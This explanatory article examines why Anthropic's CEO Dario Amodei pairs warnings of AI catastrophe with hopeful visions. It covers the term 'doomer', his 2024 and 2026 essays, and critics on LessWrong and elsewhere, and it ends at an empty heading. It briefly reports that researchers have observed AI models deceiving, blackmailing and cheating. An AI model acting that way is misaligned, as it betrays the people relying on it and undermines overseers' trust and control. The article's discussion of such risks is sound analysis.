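# Why Anthropic's chief executive pairs warnings of AI catastrophe with visions of a far better world

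## Who Dario Amodei is and what the word "doomer" means

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. He worked in biology and neuroscience before he turned to AI. In 2021 he and several colleagues left OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and started Anthropic because they were concerned about the safety of the systems the industry was building. Anthropic now builds and sells such systems itself. In November 2023 The Economist put its value at $25bn in *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that by September 2026 the company was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Amodei therefore stands to grow very rich from the product he warns the public about.

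In 2025 Amodei told Axios that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Yet he has also written at length about the diseases AI could cure and the poverty it could end. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) complained that his interest in risk led people to take him for a pessimist or "doomer" who expected AI to be mostly bad, a view he said he did not hold at all.

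### Where the word came from

"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI. On internet forums about peak oil in the 2000s, it meant someone who expected society to collapse once oil ran short. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon of a young man in a dark beanie who had stopped trying. Writers on climate then used the word for people who thought it was too late to avert catastrophe. Most of these doomers had given up hope of preventing the disaster, whatever else they did about it. People arguing about AI inherited the word and its association with despair, but applied it to many who had not despaired.

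Two public statements in the spring of 2023 gave critics many people to call "doomers". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the first as an open letter on 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

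The letter did not call for a "pause on AI development in general", and it ended by saying that humanity could have a "flourishing future with AI" and a long "AI summer" in which to enjoy the systems it already had. So Amodei did not invent the practice of pairing a warning with a promise. But the letter's promise takes up only one short paragraph and mentions no specific disease, country or date.

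The other statement, released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It did not mention AI's promise. Amodei signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, as did his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with two Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show experts how many others shared them.

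The same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The Economist later pointed out that none of the companies behind the statement had paused its own work on more powerful models.

The counter-attack came from accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few restraints. Since 2022, some of them had called their movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that mocks effective altruism, the movement devoted to doing the most good, many of whose members worry about AI. Their best-known ally was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word manifesto attacking "doomers", according to *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023). Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* quotes him describing a "cult"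 that had drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors along with "fringe characters". On the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen wrote that developing AI was "far from a risk that we should fear" and was "a moral obligation".

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* argues that e/acc became more than a private joke among programmers because many technologists felt that public worry about their whole industry had gone too far, a grievance that had little to do with AI safety. The quarrel reached the general press in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, reported Andreessen's fury at the "doomer" movement. The Economist divided Silicon Valley into "doomers", who thought unchecked AI threatened human existence and wanted stricter rules, and "boomers",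 who played that fear down. It counted Amodei among the doomers. It also noted that the split followed commercial interest fairly closely, since the doomers tended to be rich early movers with proprietary models and the boomers tended to be firms trying to catch up.

People other than accelerationists also used "doomer" as a criticism. Salon (2024) published the charge that the loudest doomers had started and sustained the race to build human-level AI, and had sped it up more than the accelerationists had. Anthropic is an obvious target for that charge. Other writers used the label simply for one end of the range of reasonable opinion. A columnist in Prospect, a British magazine, reassured readers that "you don't have to be a doomer or accelerationist" to see that present AI systems will shape knowledge.

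### Four positions under one label

*What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on AISafety.info, a reference site run by specialists and volunteers, describes four positions associated with the label. Three are beliefs about extinction, and the fourth is a position on policy that people who use the label tend to mix in with them.

"Doomer" can mean someone who thinks disaster is certain and prevention pointless, as it does in the climate debate. AISafety.info considers this type uncommon among people who worry about AI. Others think disaster is likely but still worth fighting; the site's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in California. A larger and more respectable group thinks disaster is possible, and grave enough to justify giving something up to prevent it. People who signed the extinction statement committed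 themselves to roughly this view. The word can also mean someone who wants development to stop, whether for six months or until a condition is met. In 2025, for instance, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

The view that development should stop is independent of the other three. Someone who puts the odds of extinction at 3% may want a halt because the expected number of deaths is still very large, while someone who puts them far higher may keep building in the belief that others would do it anyway and do it worse. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during the crisis of November 2023, had described himself that August as a doomer who was also "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build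 human-level AI, in a post reproduced by Dazed.

Amodei thinks an AI disaster is possible and would be grave, but he does not think it is certain. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of halting or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that other companies and then authoritarian states would continue developing it. By September 2026 he was asking for a slowdown, though still not for a halt.

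Whether Amodei thinks disaster is likely depends on the scale used. AISafety.info reports Rob Bensinger's attempt to replace "doomer" with bands of probability: below 2% a person is an "AGI risk fractionalist", from about 2% to 20% "AGI-wary", from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and above 80% "AGI-grim". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people in all areas.) Amodei's 25% would make him alarmed, one band above Hinton, whose estimate of 10% to 20% counts as wary. But the comparison is shaky, because Hinton was estimating the chance of human extinction, whereas Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which could happen without killing everyone.

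So when a critic calls Amodei a doomer and he denies it, both may be right by their own definitions. Amodei has since added a definition that concerns manner as much as belief, under which "doomerism" includes thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. His opponents are not the only people confused about the word. In *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer had assumed that it meant a person who puts the odds of doom above 80% or so, then asked around at a party and found that people understood it differently. The post's main objection is that "doomer" names a kind of person, with a rival group, whereas "Given this evidence, I believe X" is a claim that a person can easily revise. The objection seems sound, and it applies to "accelerationist" as well.

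### Powerful AI, misalignment and the pairing

Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and writing. It can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, including sending instructions to people and ordering materials. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or in teams. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In October 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years off. Both times he allowed that it could take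 much longer.

Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Misuse is when a system obeys someone who wants to do harm, such as a terrorist or a dictator. Amodei says researchers have already seen AI models deceive, blackmail and cheat. He treats misalignment as a real risk but denies that it is inevitable. He also worries about misuse and economic upheaval, which could happen even if AI systems do what they are told.

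Amodei defines powerful AI in almost the same words in his hopeful 2024 essay and his dark 2026 one. The shared definition connects the two views because the AI that might cure cancer is the same AI that might help someone build a plague, and one cannot believe in its power for the first purpose and dismiss it for the second. From here on, "the pairing" means presenting catastrophic risks and very large benefits of AI together, in one text or in companion texts, as two halves of one view. Andreessen's manifesto is not an example because he sees little to fear, and neither is the extinction statement, since it offers no hopeful vision. Amodei thinks most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be, and that the risks are "the only thing standing between us" and the good future.

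The main occasions run as follows:

- October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace*, on what powerful AI could do for health, poverty, government and work.
- May 2025: warnings that AI could eliminate a large share of entry-level office jobs.
- Summer 2025: his angry public response to the label "doomer".
- 26 January 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology*, the companion essay on risks, which runs to 20,000 words by the count of Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.
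- August 2026: a dispute over whether his message is too negative.
- September 2026: a call for "pacing", his word for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting development, in a text that opens with the benefits.

### Three effects on an audience

The question of whether Amodei's optimism helps or hurts his warnings is too vague to answer as it stands, because a warning can have three different effects. It can convince listeners that the danger is real, change how much they trust the speaker, and make them willing to support action that has a downside for them, such as a law that delays products they would like to use. One of these can change without the others.

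A week in September 2026 showed that warnings of catastrophe can affect belief, trust and willingness to make sacrifices differently. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", which drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him in public, writing "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%. The effect on belief was large, or at least highly visible. Axios observed that such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but that outside it sounds like the odds on a plane nobody would board, and that people were increasingly hearing it as an alarm. Many readers distrusted the warning, taking Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or calculated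 fear marketing ahead of the stock-market listing. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, but Americans had already soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, so voters may back restraint without believing the warnings about extinction.

Axios quoted only warnings from Coxon and Hubinger, with no mention of benefits such as cured diseases, and Hubinger was still accused of marketing. Leaving out the hope evidently does not protect a speaker from Anthropic against that suspicion, though one episode cannot show whether including it would have worked better.

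Amodei's pairing of warnings with hopeful visions may affect readers in opposing ways. A reader may take a warning more seriously from a man who obviously loves the technology, or may come away with a vague sense that things will probably be fine. Candour about both sides may look like honesty, or like marketing, since Anthropic hopes to sell the benefits. The effect on readers' willingness to make sacrifices for safety is the hardest to guess. A vivid picture of the good future gives people something worth protecting, but also a reason not to delay it. If powerful AI would cure a disease within ten years of its arrival, then delaying that arrival by two years means more patients die waiting for the cure. A reader could finish one of Amodei's essays convinced of the danger, well disposed towards its author, and less willing than before to slow AI development.

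## October 2024: the essay on what could go right

Amodei opens *Machines of Loving Grace* by denying that he is a doomer and calling the risks "the only thing" standing between humanity and a good future. If he is right, anyone who wants the cures AI could bring also has reason to support safety research.

"The only thing" is an overstatement, even by his own account. Later in the essay he names corruption, weak institutions, dictators and people who refuse treatment as other obstacles, and he writes that the best outcome for poor countries is "not what happens by default".

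### Why he had kept quiet about the benefits

Amodei admits that he and Anthropic had said little about the good their technology might do, and he gives four reasons. One is that talking about risks does more good, because market forces will deliver AI and many of its benefits whatever he says, while people can still change the odds of a disaster. Another is that he wanted to avoid sounding like a propagandist. He thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", traders' slang for praising an investment you already hold.

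His other two reasons concern tone. Amodei disliked how many public figures in AI risk, and leaders of AI companies too, talked about the world after AGI as if they would create it single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it was dangerous to see practical goals in religious terms, and fifteen months later he included this complaint in his definition of doomerism. He also thought that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration made most people take the subject less seriously. He says such things may well be possible, but the science-fiction tone carries a narrow subculture's assumptions about which future is desirable, and nobody states or defends them.

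Amodei decided to write about the benefits anyway because people need more than "a plan to fight fires". He argues that fear motivates people but "we need hope as well", meaning an outcome in which everyone is better off and for which people might put aside their quarrels. In January 2026 he added that accelerationists and safety advocates had both, oddly, failed to give people anything inspiring to fight for. The open letter of March 2023 supports his point about safety advocates, since it has only one paragraph on a long "AI summer".

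This reasoning also shaped the essay's form. Amodei thinks a concrete vision advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one, so he gives percentages and time spans even though he expects most of the details to be wrong. He treats it as obvious, without offering evidence, that hope makes people more willing to guard against danger.

### How much does being smarter help?

Amodei rejects two views of what happens once powerful AI exists. One is the Singularity, in which AI keeps building better AI until it has solved almost every technical problem. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, claims that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress. The other view is that the need for real-world data and social resistance already limit how fast progress can go, so even a superhuman intelligence would add very little.

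He explained both soon after the essay appeared, in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Believers in the Singularity, he said, conclude from a simple differential equation that every possible technology will exist five days after the first AI that surpasses humans. He thinks they neglect how long hardware takes to build and how many living systems are too complex to predict without experiments. He had more sympathy for the sceptics, who like to quote the economist Robert Solow's quip that the computer revolution shows up everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

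To find a position between the two, Amodei borrows from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Amodei proposes to treat intelligence the same way and ask of any task how much being smarter would help, and how soon. He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for the result of the one before.
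- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power buys only a little more foresight.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow down even technologies that work, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some minimum of energy.

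Over time, AI can find ways around most of these limits, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, but it can't change the laws of physics. Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He thinks this will probably happen, but he expects the other limits to make its effect on science smaller than people imagine.

The framework helps sort tasks, but it does not produce a timescale. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei called his choice of 5 to 10 years rather than 50 to 100 "just an instinct" and said he could easily be wrong. He based it largely on what he had seen while selling AI to large companies and talking to governments. In his account, a few people inside each organisation grasp what is coming, fear of competitors strengthens their case, and the barriers fall "gradually and then all at once". Customers are a reasonable source for this,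 though those who buy from Anthropic are presumably keener on AI than most.

### Fitting a century of biology into ten years

Amodei makes a more detailed argument about biology, his former field. He claims that a tiny number of discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for observing or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year. If AI raised that rate tenfold, 50 to 100 years' worth of these discoveries would arrive in 5 to 10 years, and he assumes that most other advances in medicine would follow. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

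The argument then depends on the factor of ten. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, directs robots or human assistants to carry them out, and invents new methods, rather than software that analyses other people's data. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he pictured a human professor with 1,000 AI graduate students.

He gives several reasons for thinking that more talent would mean more discoveries. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists noticed CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects often began as small, neglected ones, so money cannot have been the main constraint. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so many AI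 systems could pursue them at once.

Amodei predicts a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because experiments take a certain time, and researchers need several rounds of them to learn what they cannot deduce by logic. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. These views are consistent because more copies of the AI could let a laboratory network run more projects at once, but could not shorten the wait for a mouse to grow old.

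Drug trials are the obvious weak point, since they can last for years. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs with small benefits. The average new cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need a huge study to detect the effect. Drugs that work very well get through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and he thinks two months might have been enough. If a good drug takes about a year from start to finish and needs only a few attempts, the whole process fits into a decade.

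McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, shares Amodei's ambition but thinks he mostly passes over the tools biologists would need to achieve it. McCarty, who writes for the science publisher Asimov Press, argues that inventions like CRISPR ultimately come from a deeper understanding of cells, which requires slow and expensive experiments. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA, after falling 200-fold in 25 years, has not dropped since 2020. Nobody can reliably predict whether a given plant gene will work in a bacterium without testing it. McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects. To find the cause, a robot would have needed to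 notice the oily residue the chemical left.

Amodei lists the same bottlenecks, so he and McCarty differ mainly over how many discoveries are waiting for a good idea and how many for better measurements. CRISPR is a strong example for Amodei, but he chose it knowing that the idea had worked, and late successes don't show how many other ideas have stalled for lack of data. If McCarty is right, AI biologists might spend their first years building faster and cheaper ways to experiment, which would delay the decade of rapid progress. The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei acknowledges.

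### The predictions and how firmly he holds them

The 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, and Amodei does not claim to know when that will be. On what he calls an aggressive timeline, his medical predictions would come true 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036. When asked for a date on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a straight-line extrapolation pointed to 2026 or 2027, but that he did not fully believe it. He added that people would quote the years and leave out his doubts.

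| Area | What he thinks could happen in the 5 to 10 years | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease; 95% fewer cancer cases and deaths; prevention of Alzheimer's and most genetic disease; a lifespan of 150 years | Most confident here, though he expects errors in the details |
| Neuroscience and mind | Cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction; help with everyday anger, anxiety and poor concentration | Optimistic, but "very uncertain" about conditions rooted in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy |
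| Economic development and poverty | About half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries; poor countries become healthier than rich ones are now; their economies grow by 20% a year | Optimistic about health, "hopeful, though not confident" about growth |
| Peace and governance | A lasting advantage for democracies; fairer courts and better public services | Success is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely" |
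| Work and meaning | People keep an economic role at first; later, society needs a new way to share out wealth | He admits "a lack of clear answers" |

Some of these figures go beyond the trends Amodei cites for them. He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and infers that human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. But at 2% a year, the death rate would fall by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. AI would therefore have to improve on the trend as well as speed it up. Amodei suggests it might do so through drugs that stop tumours at an early stage and treatments fitted to each cancer's genome.

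The prediction of a 150-year lifespan has weaker support. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. That increase came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, while a second doubling would require doctors to slow ageing. Amodei acknowledges the difference but still relies on the trend. He adds that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. He also concedes in a footnote that it may not be possible to tell within the decade whether lifespans have doubled. When the Indian newspaper Financial Express retold the essay in 2026, it opened with the 150-year lifespan and left out most of the caveats.

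Amodei treats health and economic growth in poor countries separately. Health campaigns have already wiped out smallpox and nearly wiped out polio, and a vaccine that people need only once is much easier to distribute than repeated treatment. Economic growth depends on governments, and corruption can defeat a good plan. His "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth would double the rate that the most successful East Asian economies achieved in the late 20th century. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would lift sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a person to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years at that rate would multiply output about six times, to roughly $12,000 a person if the population stayed the same, but five years would bring it only to about $5,000.

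Amodei is least confident about peace and governance. He sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health, because dictators may also have AI and want it for propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, develop AI quickly and keep adversaries from catching up. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until even its rivals found it better to join than to compete. He hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

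He imagines that AI in democracies could help judges apply vague laws consistently and help citizens get the benefits their governments owe them. He calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and possibly "unrealistically utopian". The entente strategy is also hard to reconcile with his wish for a goal that would unite everybody, since it begins by isolating the countries he considers the worst adversaries.

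Amodei expects that while AI can do 90% of a job, the remaining 10% will keep people employed and make them more productive. He expects this to stop being true eventually, as AI becomes more capable and cheaper. A universal basic income might then be a small part of the answer, but he thinks nobody has yet described the rest well. He worries less about meaning, saying that he spends plenty of time swimming and playing video games and doesn't mind that someone else is far better at them.

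### Whether he keeps his own rules

The argument from leverage implies that a hopeful essay should concentrate on benefits that won't arrive on their own. Amodei partly does this when he insists that growth in poor countries and the survival of democracy will take deliberate effort. But he is most detailed and persuasive about medicine, where companies already have strong reasons to make progress.

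Amodei mostly avoids writing an advertisement. He barely mentions Anthropic's work, repeats that he could be wrong, and thanks outside readers such as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, including one of Brynjolfsson's objections in a footnote. But his entente strategy, in which democracies develop AI quickly in "close cooperation" with private AI companies, would be good for an American AI company such as Anthropic, and he does not point this out.

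He only partly avoids grandiosity. He gives no company the role of saviour, says that the good future will need many people's effort, and claims only "some small role" in it. But although he objects to religious language about technology, he uses a good deal of it himself. He calls that future "a thing of transcendent beauty", predicts that many who see it will be "literally moved to tears", and takes his title from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines of "loving grace" watch over everyone.

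Amodei leaves mind uploading out of his forecast because it probably falls outside the period, though he considers it "almost certainly possible in principle". But he ends with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, admitting in a footnote that he is "breaking my own rule" on science fiction. In the novel, a citizen of a humane civilisation called the Culture defeats the emperor of a brutal one at the emperor's own game. Amodei takes this as a sign that the Culture's values are a winning strategy.

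Amodei complained that science fiction contains hidden assumptions about what people should want. To his credit, he says openly that his own vision "embodies values and political choices" that some readers will reject. But in the next sentence he calls it "overdetermined", and he goes on to argue that humanity was already heading there and that AI only speeds up its arrival. A reader who does not want to live to 150, or does not want a coalition of democracies to set the terms for everyone else, may find that presumptuous.

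### A world in which everything goes right

Near the start of the essay, Amodei limits it to a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". In January 2026 he described that world as a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed". On the Lex Fridman Podcast he spoke of the beautiful future people could have "if we can just get the landmines out of the way".

Danger therefore appears mostly in asides. When Amodei lists the limits on intelligence, he notes that an aligned AI, meaning one that shares its makers' intentions, would not want to break laws or harm people. With an unaligned one, he adds in brackets, "we're back to talking about risks". In his medical forecast, he predicts the defeat of nearly all "natural" infectious disease, a wording that excludes engineered plagues. Only dictatorship gets a full discussion, presumably because no one can describe good government without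 discussing it.

His timetable of 5 to 10 years partly depends on the same condition. One of his five limits is that progress must respect laws and people's consent, and that limit binds an AI only if the AI accepts it. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a system which declared itself "dictator of the world" could do some things faster, though biology and physics would still slow it down. Even if AI respects the limit, Amodei suspects that the pace he describes is close to the most that society could absorb without "extreme turbulence".

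Because the prediction is conditional, he can also leave out the odds. "If everything goes right, most cancer disappears" is consistent with a 5% chance of catastrophe and with a 50% chance, and he gives no figure for either catastrophe or success. He also doesn't say how much time the safety work would need, or how long he would delay the cures to allow for it. Under his entente strategy, a coalition must stay ahead of its rivals, which leaves it less time to check that its own systems are safe.

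## How readers took the October 2024 essay

*Machines of Loving Grace* won over some readers because they already knew Amodei as a worrier. One was Ralph Losey, a lawyer writing for EDRM, a group for specialists in electronic evidence. In *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, he contrasted Amodei with Sam Altman, who had been making similar promises for years. Losey thought Altman was a salesman who lacked the "gravitas" and scientific knowledge to back up such predictions. He found Amodei's optimism refreshing, and believable because Amodei had a doctorate in biophysics, had done research at Stanford's medical school and had a reputation for gloom.

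Losey trusted the hope because of Amodei's earlier warnings. Amodei also needs the hope to make people take the warnings more seriously, and Losey's reaction is not evidence of that. He thought that positive visions motivate people to "do the hard work to improve AI", which is different from accepting limits on it. He also wrote that many of Amodei's "joyful visions" could begin to come true as early as 2026, but Amodei had given that year for powerful AI itself, not for the cures.

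People who had worked with Amodei had other reasons to trust him. Within a week or so, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the essay in *AI #86*, including one from Catherine Olsson. She recalled asking colleagues who were trying to build AGI in 2016 what they thought would happen if they succeeded. Some had no idea, but Amodei pointed her to long documents he had already written on the question.

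Losey mentions other readers, cynics who thought Amodei only wanted to raise more money. He rejects their view, though he grants that money, fame and power also motivate people in the field. The cynics had some grounds, since Anthropic relied on investors to pay for ever larger models, and investors like to hear that such models will eliminate most cancer. Such suspicion reduces trust in Amodei, but it need not change anyone's beliefs about the danger of AI.

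Readers on both sides compared Amodei with Sam Altman. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who expects AI to end badly, called Amodei "another Sam Altman figure, another Icarus". Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who says he also worries a good deal about the risks, replied that the two men were very different.

### The argument on LessWrong

The comparison with Altman also set off the most detailed argument about the essay, in the comments on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who fear an AI catastrophe. One reader credited Amodei with sharing his reasoning better than Altman had lately. Another replied that this was literally true but that the essay was not much less deceptive, or, in the critic's milder word, "filtered". The critic thought Amodei had chosen ideas that would best build "a positive narrative for AI" rather than those that would best help people understand what was coming. The critic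 supposed that Altman did the same but was worse at it.

One reader defended the essay against a critic, saying it seemed coherent for Amodei to begin with how much he worries about the risks and then explain that he will describe the upside. The critic replied that neither "extinction" nor "disempowerment" appeared anywhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's own. "Existential" appeared three times by the critic's count, once in a description of another organisation's work and once in a label in a paper. Anthropic wrote instead about "catastrophic" risk, a word that most readers would also apply to an accident costing $100 million. OpenAI, by contrast, mentioned extinction in the second paragraph of a page about its safety research.

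The critic then set out a dilemma. If Amodei did not take extinction seriously, he was betraying employees who had joined Anthropic because they thought he did. If he did take it seriously, a company worth more than $10 billion had published a long, readable account of AI's benefits and nothing comparable on the danger, which would leave the public with a distorted picture. The critic did not expect Amodei to follow the essay soon with an equally thorough account of the risks.

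A defender pointed out that Amodei had treated existential risk as a serious possibility in his written testimony to the Senate in July 2023, and had signed the extinction statement. The defender also argued that the essay takes safe AI as its premise, and that writing for the public leaves very little room for nuance. The critic answered that this might explain one essay but not a pattern across everything Anthropic had written.

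An Anthropic employee in the discussion said that, as far as they knew, everything in the essay honestly reflected Amodei's beliefs. He was writing for people who had not already worked out how quickly AI might dismantle the planet Mercury, and the employee did not think it dishonest to leave such things out. The employee personally saw a 30% to 40% chance of developments on that scale, much stranger than the future Amodei described, within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years, if powerful AI came from roughly today's methods.

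The critic's underlying complaint is sound, although the word search was a crude test. It missed the Senate testimony, and the critic admitted to having heard none of Amodei's podcast interviews. But few people who would enjoy an essay about curing cancer also read Senate testimony, and signing a one-sentence statement that someone else wrote does not explain how AI might kill people. The critic mainly worried that readers who hear in detail only about the cures may think the danger smaller than Amodei does. The omission could also make readers trust him less, though only those who follow Anthropic closely enough to notice it.

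Amodei answered much of this complaint in January 2026, fifteen months after the hopeful essay, with *The Adolescence of Technology*. It is longer than the earlier essay, which ran to 14,000 words, and addresses the same broad public. Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei did less about the complaint over vocabulary. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz observed that Amodei writes about "autonomy" where he could have written "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". Mowshowitz considered this a major weakness because it gives people who don't want to listen an easy way to avoid the point. Also, someone who read about the cures in 2024 may not have read about the risks in 2026.

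### The assumption that AI will be safe

Mowshowitz liked the essay "a lot". He compared Amodei's assumption, that powerful AI will do what people want, with an old joke in which an economist stranded with a tin of food proposes to "assume a can opener". He did not object to the thought experiment, but he thought readers could easily mistake it for a forecast of what will happen by default. His own view was that, by default, nobody will solve the problem of controlling such systems.

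He also argued that Amodei's assumptions about AI change between chapters. In the chapters on medicine, Amodei needs to assume only that AI helps people. In the chapter on government, he asks whether democracies or dictators will command it. But the method developers use to make an AI obey may largely determine whom it obeys, so Amodei cannot assume that the problem of making it obey is solved and then treat the question of who commands it as separate. This seems a stronger objection than the complaint that Amodei left out the danger, because it applies even if readers accept his premise.

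Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the essay to a list of wonderful things people could do if they could shape nuclear explosions at will, such as staging light shows and cutting materials precisely. He said nobody knows how to shape the explosion, so its size is little evidence of how good the results could be. He thought Amodei was implicitly forecasting enormous progress in controlling AI, and he could not see where that progress would come from.

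Habryka is a little hard on Amodei, who states his assumption openly. Knowing how large the benefits would be also helps show how much safety research is worth. But the size of the benefits is no evidence of how likely they are, and vivid detail can make readers forget the difference. Like the critic in the comments, Habryka worried about what readers would believe about the danger.

Critch defended the essay because he thought AI developers needed a shared answer to the question "What future are we fighting for?", and he mostly agreed with Amodei's. He conceded that it was not the best reading for someone drafting laws, but he did not consider lawmakers its most important audience. A LessWrong commenter, however, guessed that Amodei might be trying to persuade politicians to take a radical future seriously. If that guess is right, Critch's concession is serious, because lawmakers decide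 what restrictions everyone else has to accept.

Critch was 97% sure that controlling AI was not intractable, but he put the chance that nobody would solve it at 25%. Mowshowitz thought the 97% was absurdly confident and pointed out that Anthropic itself expressed far more uncertainty. The 25% matters more here, because someone who accepts a one in four chance of failure has good reason to want the warnings and the cures in the same essay.

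Amodei expected some readers to find his future "pretty tame", and in a footnote he advised them to "touch grass", internet slang for spending time in the real world. Several of them still objected. Ajeya Cotra, who studies how fast AI might advance, read the essay as a lower bound on what would be possible with the largest risks removed. A commenter on LessWrong saw no argument for why AI should stay only slightly smarter than the smartest people for 5 to 10 years. Matthew Barnett, another forecaster, disliked Amodei's remark that tameness was "good from a societal perspective", because he thought a prediction should describe what is likely, whether or not society is ready to hear it. The economist Tyler Cowen, by contrast, expected human imperfections, institutions and laws to slow progress more than Amodei did.

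These disputes about speed also affect how dangerous AI seems. Millions of brilliant, tireless biologists sound like a workforce that a government could supervise, unlike an intelligence far beyond any human's. A reader who pictures only the biologists will probably find the warnings about losing control exaggerated. Amodei expects AI to keep improving, but he devotes most of his detail to the earlier, less alarming stage.

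Amodei's wish to keep religion out of the subject also met resistance. Roon, a pseudonymous poster with a large following in the AI industry, thought it irresponsible to describe the transformation of civilisation without using religious terms. Roon argued that building great things requires grandiosity, so the quasi-religious attitude that Amodei later attributed to doomers existed among enthusiasts too.

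### Tegmark and the race for AI

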